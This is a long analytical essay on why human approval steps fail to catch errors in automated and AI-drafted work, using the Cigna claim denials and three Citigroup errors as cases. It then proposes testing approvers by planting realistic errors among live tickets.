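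A company executive who helped design the system told ProPublica that medical directors didn't review the patient's file. The usual review of a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously just paid many of these bills. In 2014, it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Even a short doctor's review would have used up part of that saving.

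Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so its medical directors would seldom have learned that a denial was wrong. Appeals could also be slow. When one patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, a second Cigna doctor upheld it, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The directors did, however, receive a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

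Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described the process as a way to pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, it said that PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It also said that medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to its clients. It described the software as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI, and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm".

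These points matter for judging the harm to patients, but they don't show how long doctors spent on each review. The software pays the 94% of claims without a doctor, so that figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors review the rest. Cigna also didn't offer another figure for the time per denial. Whether the software counts as an algorithm doesn't matter here either, since people can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a language model.

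The patients' lawsuit against Cigna is still in court. Courthouse News reported that a court dismissed some of the claims, but such a ruling doesn't decide whether the remaining allegations are true. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026.

Cigna also set time targets for work that needed more thought. According to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, the early 2022 target for approving an expensive treatment in advance was four minutes. A doctor named Day recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes. Even without a financial incentive to deny claims, a target like this makes every extra minute of checking count against the doctor.

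### What an approval rate can show

Makers of AI coding agents have published better data on approvals than banks have. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic took this as a sign of approval fatigue and offered a mode in which another AI model makes many of the decisions.

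The 93% may include many careless approvals, but the figure can't show how many, because most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless and a careful user should approve those. Some refusals probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just want the agent to solve the problem another way.

On a trading desk, the approval rate is even less informative because errors are rarer. The invented desk from the previous section has 1,200 tickets a day, of which 0.2% are wrong.

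| Approver | Tickets rejected a day | Approval rate | Errors stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error and queries nothing else | 2.4 | 99.8% | 2.4 |
| Detects 30% of errors and queries a few correct tickets | 2.2 | 99.8% | 0.7 |
| Rejects two or three tickets a day at random | 2.4 | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A manager can identify the last approver by her approval rate, but can't use it to tell the other three apart. The one who rejects at random stops about one error a year. If the firm responded to a high approval rate by setting a rejection quota, it would reward random rejection. To tell these approvers apart, the firm has to know which tickets were wrong, and one way to find out is to plant errors.

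Some people stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

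That is plausible, and for code it may be a sensible way to work. But Anthropic sells the agent, and people who had bad results may have stopped using it before they became experienced users. The approach is also poorly suited to trading, because a firm can't undo a filled order the way a programmer can often undo a bad change.

### Who takes the blame

The approver's name is on the approval even if she had no realistic chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. This can happen even if nobody planned it.

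One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that focus on those mistakes and neglect how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and situation. An approver who has four seconds to review a ticket and is then held responsible for a €45 million position would have a similar complaint.

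The foreclosure and insurance cases only partly fit her argument. Stephan became closely associated with what the press called "robo-signing", but the consent order was directed at the companies and dealt with their staffing. The patients sued Cigna companies, not the doctors who clicked. However, both cases involved thousands of decisions and became public, which made it hard to blame one person. A single bad ticket usually stays inside the firm, and a manager there may find it easier to blame the approver than to ask why she had so little time, especially if he could be liable himself.

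In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The requirement can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shifts responsibility from the institution to the person overseeing the algorithm. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting either.

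Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. If ProPublica's account is right, a doctor's signature at Cigna made a denial look like a medical decision even though the doctor hadn't opened the file. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements.

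But dropping the requirement wouldn't have given those patients a better review. The software would have denied their claims with no doctor involved, and reporters would have had no record of 1.2-second reviews to find. The stronger part of Green's argument is his demand for evidence first. A bank that wants to rely on human approval of AI-written tickets could reasonably be required to show that its approvers catch errors at the speed they actually work.

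Green's view of what people can do may also be too pessimistic. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used simulated flights to test whether people check a computer aid more carefully when they have to answer for their work. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

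The result seems to conflict with the experiment on airline pilots in the previous section, where telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. The pilots may already have felt responsible because their job demands it, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. If so, reminding professional approvers that they are responsible may achieve little.

The students could also catch the errors by looking at the gauges, and being held accountable gave them a reason to look. Accountability would give an approver more reason to worry, but it wouldn't help them check a ticket if they lack the client's message or have only four seconds to review it.

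What people are accountable for also matters. The students did better when they were accountable for accuracy or for the whole task. Cigna's monthly scorecards instead made doctors accountable for the number of cases they cleared. A desk that ranks its approvers by tickets per hour has the same problem, even if its policy manual calls for careful review.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research, found that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to justify their decision process to someone whose opinion they don't know. If they know what that person wants, they tend to go along with it. An approver usually knows that the trader wants the order sent, and if her manager only asks about delays, she knows that he wants quick approvals.

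## Warning screens and second approvers: three errors at Citigroup

Firms that worry about careless approval usually add a warning screen or a second approver. Citigroup had such controls when it made three errors. In August 2020, it sent about $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon instead of $7.8 million. In May 2022, a trader in London entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. In April 2024, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280.

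People made all three errors, but they relied on the same kinds of screens, warnings and colleagues as someone approving AI-written tickets. Those controls can fail in the same way whether a person or an AI filled in the ticket. The cases can't show how often the controls fail, because errors that a second approver stops rarely reach a newspaper or a court.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

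Two British regulators describe the 2022 error almost minute by minute in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge part of a client's order in index futures. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader built this one directly in the order system.

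The system let traders set the size of a basket either in dollars or in units of the share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each of which was worth $7,684.40:

58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The regulators put the basket at $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was just the trader's own entry with a minus sign. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the screen had the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

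### 711 warnings and one click

At 08:56, the system opened a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 of the 711 warnings as being about hard blocks, and the rest were soft. Without scrolling down, the trader could click one button to override all the soft warnings or another to cancel the whole basket, and chose to override.

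At two seconds a line, reading the list would have taken 24 minutes, longer than the roughly 14 minutes for which the basket then traded. A firm can't expect anyone to read such a list, so the only realistic choice was between overriding everything and cancelling everything.

The most important warning was at the bottom. The basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but the warning didn't show the amount, only a message that the system couldn't find the total because market data was missing. The same missing data had thus disabled both the field the trader used to check the size and the warning meant to catch a wrong size.

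The trader then saw a much better screen, a final confirmation that listed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked OK. Neither regulator explains why the trader missed that number, but a person who confirms every basket with the same click may well stop reading the text above the button.

The FCA criticised Citigroup for combining hard and soft warnings about several kinds of limit in one pop-up, and argued that a good pop-up makes traders pause and reflect. A shorter list would have helped, but the final confirmation suggests that layout wasn't the whole problem. How often people see false warnings probably matters as much as layout.

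Suppose a desk sends 1,000 baskets a month, one has the wrong size, and 200, including the wrong one, trigger a warning. A trader who overrides every warning is right 199 times out of 200. If the firm raises the limit so that only ten baskets trigger a warning, one warning in ten is real and people have a good reason to read it. But the higher limit also lets smaller errors through without a warning. The same trade-off applies when AI drafting tools highlight fields where the model's confidence is low. If almost every ticket has a highlighted field, approvers will learn to ignore the highlighting.

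### Why the hard blocks stopped only part of the basket

The London order system had hard blocks on each line of a basket, at $2 billion and at 200 million shares. The average line in the wrong basket was worth:

$444 billion ÷ 349 ≈ $1.27 billion

The error had multiplied every line by about 7,700, so a line reached $2 billion only if the trader had meant to sell more than about $260,000 of that share. The average line was meant to be $166,000, so a typical line passed. The hard blocks stopped 58 lines and let the other 291 through.

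| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket in the order system | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |

The table also shows why the regulators appear to disagree about how much the controls blocked. In its announcement of the fine, the FCA says that controls blocked $255 billion and that $189 billion went to the trading algorithm. That counts as blocked the seven orders that the trading system refused. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the amount that reached the trading system, $196 billion, which includes those seven orders.

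The system treated the basket as 349 separate orders, although a single typing error had made all of them wrong. Fifty-eight impossible orders in one basket are strong evidence that the other 291 are wrong too. If the system had held the whole basket when any line hit a hard block, none of it would have reached the market.

A hard block on the basket's total value would also have stopped it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had added it to the London version of the same system. London did have a hard block for orders sent directly to exchanges that were very large compared with a share's normal daily trading, but it had no such block for orders that went through Citigroup's own algorithms, as this basket did. According to the FCA, either missing block would have cancelled the whole basket. The firm added both within two weeks and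 cut the limit for a single line from $2 billion to $250 million.

The new limits still leave plenty of room for error. The $4 billion limit on a basket's total is 69 times the value of the basket the trader intended. If a trader typed one zero too many and created a $580 million basket, both the total and the average line of about $1.7 million would pass the hard blocks. The $100 million soft limit would still produce a warning, but somebody would have to read it. Better hard blocks would have prevented the 2022 incident, but firms would still need warnings that people take seriously.

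### The teams that were supposed to notice

The regulators don't describe a second person approving the basket before it left the order system. Two teams were supposed to monitor the orders once they were trading, and both had, or could have had, the information they needed to raise the alarm.

The team that normally watched this desk was on leave, so a team that mainly looked after clients' orders was covering for it. Within six seconds, the covering team's monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, all linked to the same trader. The team didn't pass them on. European share prices were falling sharply, and the team was busy answering clients' questions, calling other desks and reading the news to find out why. It didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

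The second team had the opposite problem, because its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about orders that automatic controls had suspended. The team emailed its colleagues at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

Citigroup had known about a similar weakness since 2018. In May of that year, a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Staff saw the alert about the purchase, split the order and bought two million shares, but they didn't see the alert about the sale until the auction was over. With no sale to offset it, the purchase moved the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the monitoring system didn't link related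 orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in turn. The bank's review recommended ranking the alerts.

In 2022, the trader found the mistake. At 09:07, the trader opened a separate risk system to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices, but it showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and the amount was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million on them. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

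The trader had missed the error in the value field, the list of warnings and the final confirmation, but recognised it within minutes in the risk system. The risk system showed the position that resulted from the actual trades, and the trader already knew roughly what that position should be. This suggests that giving the same person a different source of information can help more than having a different person check the trade.

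### Three approvers and one misunderstood field

The Revlon payment had more human approval than the 2022 basket. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, administered a loan to Revlon, collecting money from the company and passing it on to the lenders. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, set out the facts in a February 2021 judgment. An appeal court repeated his account in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), with a few changes that it said were not meant to alter his findings.

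Revlon was rearranging part of the loan, and Citibank had to pay all the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The practical way to do this in the bank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, the roughly $900 million Revlon had borrowed, to an internal account so it wouldn't leave the bank. According to the bank's manual, they had to enter that account in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund", but they entered it only in "principal".

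Three people had to accept the payment. One contractor entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval. Furman found that all three believed it was enough to enter the internal account in the "principal" field. The manager looked for that account on the screen and found it where he expected it, but he was applying the same wrong rule as the two contractors. A fourth approver who believed the same thing would have approved the payment too.

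Flexcube also displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Staff would have expected that warning on a correct payment too, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank. A warning that appears equally often on right and wrong tickets doesn't help an approver tell them apart. If the warning had shown $900 million beside the intended $7.8 million, staff could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the three fields.

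Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but managers acting for others refused to return more than $500 million. They argued that they had taken the money for a genuine repayment, and the amounts matched, to the cent, what Revlon owed the lenders. Furman ruled that the lenders could keep it. The appeal court vacated his judgment in September 2022, and a central reason was that the loan wasn't due until three years after Citibank paid it. Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

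The appeal court changed who was entitled to the money but accepted the findings about how the three people made the mistake, so its reversal doesn't weaken the evidence about the approval step.

A shared misunderstanding of this kind could do more damage when AI drafts the tickets, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Approvers who learned a settlement convention from the model's tickets will see nothing unusual in the wrong ones.

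### What the third employee could see

*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) traces the $81 trillion credit to four payments worth $280 in total, based on an internal account and people familiar with the incident. In mid-March 2024, a screen for possible sanctions violations stopped the payments on their way to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they still wouldn't go through normally, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros. The employee needed to delete them but didn't.

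A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Citigroup disputes how dangerous this was. *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that the bank did not confirm the amount, but said that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that it could not have made a payment of that size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This explanation is very plausible for $81 trillion, more than 500 times the bank's market value. It is less reassuring about a $280 payment that became $280,000, because the bank routinely makes payments of that size.

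Anna Kooi, an accountant interviewed for *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), suggested that gaps in training, poorly set alerts or complacency might have been to blame. Any of these may have contributed, but the screen itself seems the more obvious cause. It came prefilled with a wrong amount that a person had to remove, and few people had practice using it. Citigroup concluded that it should automate more manual work, but these transactions needed manual entry because the normal system couldn't process them. As a firm automates more, its staff use the manual fallback less often and will know less about its quirks when they need it.

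The third employee probably caught the error because it was easier to see in the account balances, not because he or she was more careful than the two who missed it. Those two handled the payment's entry, where the mistake was a string of zeros on an unfamiliar form. The third saw the payment's effect on balances that normally stay within some range, so an extra $81 trillion was obvious. An extra zero that turned $280 into $2,800 would not have stood out from the account's other movements.

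This limits how well later checks can catch ordinary AI errors. A ticket that puts €3 million of bonds into the wrong fund won't move a market or distort a bank's total balances. To find the error, somebody has to compare the ticket with the client's instruction or reconcile that fund's positions with a separate record.

Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report that counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 the year before. A near miss here means the bank processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. Former regulators and risk managers told them that so many near misses of this size were unusual. But banks don't have to report near misses, so there are no comprehensive figures for comparison, and nobody outside the bank can tell how many of Citigroup's had passed a second approver.

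### When two misses are independent

In theory, a second approver is very effective. If two people check the same ticket and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is:

chance both miss = first approver's miss rate × second approver's miss rate

If two approvers each miss 30% of errors independently, both miss 9% (0.30 × 0.30). Of 100 wrong tickets, nine would get past both, and a third independent approver would reduce that to about three. This arithmetic is the main reason a four-eyes or six-eyes rule sounds so safe.

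Independence means the second approver is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That assumption is reasonable if approvers miss errors through random lapses, such as glancing at a phone, but not if some errors don't show on the screen both approvers use.

Suppose that 25 of the 100 wrong tickets come from an AI's misreading of the client's message, and the approval screen shows only the AI's version. Neither approver can catch these. The other 75 errors are visible, and each approver misses one in 15 of them at random. A single approver lets through 25 + 5 = 30 errors, exactly as before. For two approvers:

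errors that both miss = 25 + 75 × (1/15) × (1/15) ≈ 25.3

| | Independent misses | Same screen |
|---|---|---|
| Errors one approver misses | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Errors two approvers miss | 9 of 100 | about 25 of 100 |
| Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches | 70% | about 16% |

An individual approver detects 70% of errors in both columns, so testing approvers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference between them. The bottom row is the one that matters to a firm deciding whether to add a second approver. For the Revlon error, the figure in that row was zero because all three people used the same wrong rule.

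The second approver's value in money can be calculated from the same row. On the desk from the previous section, 0.2% of tickets are wrong and an escaped error costs €20,000 on average. If the first approver misses 30% of errors, the remaining loss averages €12 per ticket. An independent second approver saves €8.40 of that with a 90-second check that costs €1.50. A second approver who uses the same screen saves about €1.90, so the check barely covers its cost. If the average error costs €5,000, the same-screen check saves less than €0.50 and the firm loses money on it.

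The second approver also needs time, which many desks don't have. Take the six-field ticket from the earlier example about haste, and suppose a desk has two approvers who can spend a combined 60 seconds on each ticket, enough to compare four fields. As before, each notices 90% of the errors in any field she compares. If they divide the tickets between them, each ticket gets 60 seconds from one approver, who detects 60% of errors. If both check every ticket, each has 30 seconds and compares two fields. Together they still detect 60% of errors if they choose different fields, but only 33% if both start with the quantity and the side, as people naturally might. A desk that requires a second approval without adding time may therefore catch fewer errors than one that divides the tickets.

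### What people do when a colleague is also checking

The calculations so far assume that people check as carefully in pairs as alone, but the few experiments on this suggest that they often check less carefully.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier work, including two aviation studies in which two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. Mosier and colleagues (2001) ran such a comparison with trained aircrews, so inexperience is not a good explanation. The researchers suspected social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task, but they hadn't measured how much each person checked.

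Two other experiments did measure how often people cross-checked decisions made by software, in a simulated chemical plant. Members of a pair checked less than people working alone. In one of the experiments, the two members of a pair together didn't check significantly more decisions than one person did. Cymek's 2018 paper on redundant monitoring describes the same problem.

The drop doesn't have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of a second approver. If someone working alone checks 60% of tickets, and each member of a pair checks 37% of them at random, the pair also covers about 60%. Likewise, two independent approvers who each miss 55% of errors together miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), the same as a single approver who misses 30%. If each of the two misses more than 55%, the firm would be better off with the single approver.

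These experiments differ from maker-checker because most had two people monitoring at the same time, whereas a second approver usually receives a ticket that somebody has already accepted. Knowing this may make her trust the ticket more, or make her more careful because nobody will check after her. The circuit-board experiment described earlier suggests more trust, at least when the partner has made no mistakes so far. A second approver is therefore probably most likely to relax when the colleague who accepted the ticket has an excellent record.

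### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more experience with second checkers than trading desks have with AI tickets. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient gets it. This resembles approving a ticket, because the nurses compare a name, a drug and a dose with a written order. Yet *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020), a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies hadn't established whether the second nurse checked independently.

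In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses at a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double-check. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 of those cases, about 1%. In about 93%, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be. For doses that required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

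Independent checks were rare in the study, even though the hospital requires double-checks and a wrong dose can harm a child. There were only 36, too few to show whether independent checking works. Nurses who double-checked when the rules didn't require it made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general or had a specific doubt about the dose.

Most second approvers of AI-written tickets are primed in the same way, because the ticket opens with every field filled in and often shows the first approver's name. When both approvers start from the AI's answer, they are closer to the 93% than to the 1%.

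A second approver may still be worth having because maker-checker also protects a firm against fraud. An employee who wants to send money to a friend's account needs a colleague to accept the payment. Even a mediocre checker makes this harder, because a dishonest employee can't be sure which tickets the checker will read. But such a checker is much less useful against an AI's mistakes, because the possibility of review doesn't make them less frequent.

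## How to test an approval step with planted errors

To find out what share of wrong tickets its approvers stop, a firm has to know how many wrong tickets they saw. It can't get that number from its error records, because they contain only the errors somebody noticed. Suppose approvers stop 30 wrong tickets in a quarter, and ten more come to light later through mismatched confirmations. The detection rate would appear to be 75%. If another 60 wrong tickets went through unnoticed, the real rate is 30%.

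*To Err Is Human* (2025) deals with the same problem for an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. People could check whether the mistakes it flagged were real, but to measure what share of mistakes it caught, the researchers had to insert 90 errors into 15 papers. A firm can test its approvers the same way, by mixing deliberately wrong tickets in with the real ones and blocking at a later step any that an approver accepts.

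The alternative is to recheck real tickets slowly. If 0.2% of tickets are wrong, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 to find 60 errors, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per ticket. A smaller audit is still worth doing because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought of planting.

### Choosing and building the wrong tickets

The planted errors should resemble the ones the AI actually makes on that desk. Traders' edits, past losses and the audit provide examples. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, suggests a mix of synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. Replays are realistic, but somebody caught each of the original errors, so they are probably easier to catch than average.

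Some planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewers check them. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Human approvers may miss different kinds of errors, but when a ticket lacks the client's price limit, there is no wrong number on the screen to notice.

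Each test ticket should contain one planted error that the approver could find with the information she has. Such errors are hard to create. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI's scores for teaching videos, after replacing some scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. The researchers had to discard eight of the 34 planted scores, because the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. For the rest, given one planted score and one correct score at random, the experts would agree less with the planted one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

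A firm can test whether its planted errors are detectable by giving them to a colleague who has the same screen as the approver and plenty of time. If the colleague can't find an error, the approver lacks the information to catch it, and the firm should fix that before measuring how carefully she checks.

The easiest way to create a realistic planted error is to copy a current ticket and change something the AI might have got wrong. The ticket has to be current because all the prices on yesterday's would be out of date. If the amount is changed from €5 million to €50 million, the software must also recalculate the interest and allocations, as it would after a real copying error. Otherwise the approver can find the planted error by noticing that the numbers disagree, which wouldn't help her find a real one.

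### Keeping planted tickets out of the market

A planted ticket that the approver accepts is a wrong order with a valid approval, so something other than the approver has to stop it. The safest arrangement gives it no route to the market. A separate test system sends the planted ticket and receives the approval instead of the order system. As a second barrier, the firm's order gateway can block any outgoing ticket that is on a list of planted tickets, and hold all tickets if it can't read the list. The two barriers shouldn't depend on the same data, since a single missing price feed disabled two safeguards in Citigroup's 2022 error.

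Before planting any errors, the firm should run correct tickets through the test route and confirm that none of them reaches a dealer, a position report or a payment system. It should also start with small amounts, to limit the loss if both barriers fail. But approvers may check large tickets more carefully, so a test with small ones can't show how they handle a €50 million order, and the firm should test that in a simulator.

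The test also needs a coordinator who is ready to step in when an approver rightly picks up the phone to check a planted error. Otherwise, she may ask a client about an order the client never placed. The coordinator can tell her it was a test once she has decided whether to approve the ticket.

Some banks may refuse to put planted tickets in a live queue. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that US banks are keeping their test environments for AI agents isolated from their everyday systems. A planted ticket would break that isolation because it enters the live systems, at least as far as the approval screen. A bank could run the test in a copy of its systems instead, but the approvers would then know they were being tested.

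### What a perfect score proves

Suppose approvers catch all 60 errors in a test. Their miss rate could still be well above zero, because people who miss one error in 50 would get a perfect score about 30% of the time:

chance of catching all n = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For a test with no misses, it is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

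With 60 planted errors, the limit is 4.9%. On the invented desk with 1,200 tickets a day, 0.2% of them wrong, approvers see about 600 wrong tickets a year, and a miss rate of 4.9% would let about 29 of them through. To bring the limit down to 1%, the approvers would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row. *Counting the Bandages* uses the same formula to work out how many clean AI drafts someone must audit before it is safe to stop checking them.

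### A test with 45 misses

Most desks won't catch every planted error. In a hypothetical example, a firm plants 120 errors over 20 working days, half of them during the rush after 16:30, and four approvers share the work.

| Planted error | Caught before 16:30 | Caught after 16:30 | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 36 of 40 |
| Wrong fund | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 25 of 40 |
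| Stale price | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 14 of 40 |
| All | 48 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 75 of 120 |

A planted error counts as caught only if the approver rejects or queries the ticket because of that error, so the approval screen has to require a reason. The firm should also count the correct tickets the approver rejects or queries, since someone who rejected every ticket would stop every planted error.

The overall detection rate is 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 71%. But this rate depends heavily on which errors the firm planted. If it had planted only wrong quantities before 16:30, it would have reported a rate of 100%.

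To estimate the rate for real errors, the firm has to weight each result by how common that error is. Suppose 70% of real errors are stale prices, 20% are wrong funds and 10% are wrong quantities, and 40% of each kind arrive in the rush:

before 16:30: 0.1 × 100% + 0.2 × 85% + 0.7 × 55% = 65.5%

after 16:30: 0.1 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.7 × 15% = 26.5%

overall: 0.6 × 65.5% + 0.4 × 26.5% ≈ 50%

The separate results also suggest what to fix. Approvers miss nearly half of the stale prices even when the desk is quiet, so they probably need a current price on the screen. They catch most of the wrong funds until the rush begins, so they probably miss the later ones for lack of time.

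The individual results are imprecise, though. Catching 3 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 5% to 36%, so approvers who catch 6 of 20 next month may not have improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a firm needs about 80 planted errors of that kind before the change and 80 after it. These calculations assume that each planted error is an independent trial. If one careless approver accounts for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger.

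How long an approver has been working may matter as well as the time of day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate of airport screeners under high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of this work at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. An approver may sit at her screen for hours, so the firm should also record how long she had been working when each planted error arrived.

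### Repeating the test and setting a workload limit

A test result applies only to the model, screen and level of traffic tested. The firm should repeat the test when any of these changes, using the same mix of planted errors so that the results are comparable. Continuously planting a few errors between the larger tests can reveal changes that nobody announced.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer but doesn't give a number. A firm can use the same test results to help set one, by comparing detection rates at different numbers of tickets per hour. If approvers catch 80% of planted errors at 30 tickets an hour and 50% at 60, the firm can decide where between the two to set the limit.

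The Gradient Institute's report also proposes a comparison that needs no planted errors. Reviewers first judge past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, and the firm then compares those answers with what people catch under normal load. Applied to tickets, this would show how many more errors reviewers miss when they are rushed. It would not reveal errors that reviewers miss even with enough time.

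### What the logs add

Firms can find some failures in the logs they already have of their approval screens, but these logs can't replace a test. If the client's message opens in a separate window and the approver never opened it, she can't have checked the ticket against the client's order unless she already knew the order. But a record that she opened the message doesn't show that she read it, and once approvers know that managers count openings, they can open the message and close it again without reading it.

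Bursts of approvals are ambiguous too. An approver who releases 20 related tickets in ten seconds may not have checked them, or may have checked them all together beforehand.

A low rejection rate may just mean that the tickets are good, and the share of rejections that are right also changes with the AI's error rate. On the invented desk, 47% of the approver's queries are right when the AI gets 5% of tickets wrong, but 32% are right when the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%. She now queries far fewer correct tickets than before, but the lower share makes it look as if she is raising more false alarms. A misleadingly high share is worse, because an approver who rejects only blatant errors will be right nearly every time and may still let most errors through.

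Logs are most useful when combined with planted errors. If most of the 45 missed errors were on screen for less than ten seconds, the approvers need more time or fewer tickets. If the approvers had the client's message open for a minute and still accepted the wrong fund, more time probably won't help much, and the firm should look at how the screen presents the message and the ticket.

### False weapons in airport luggage

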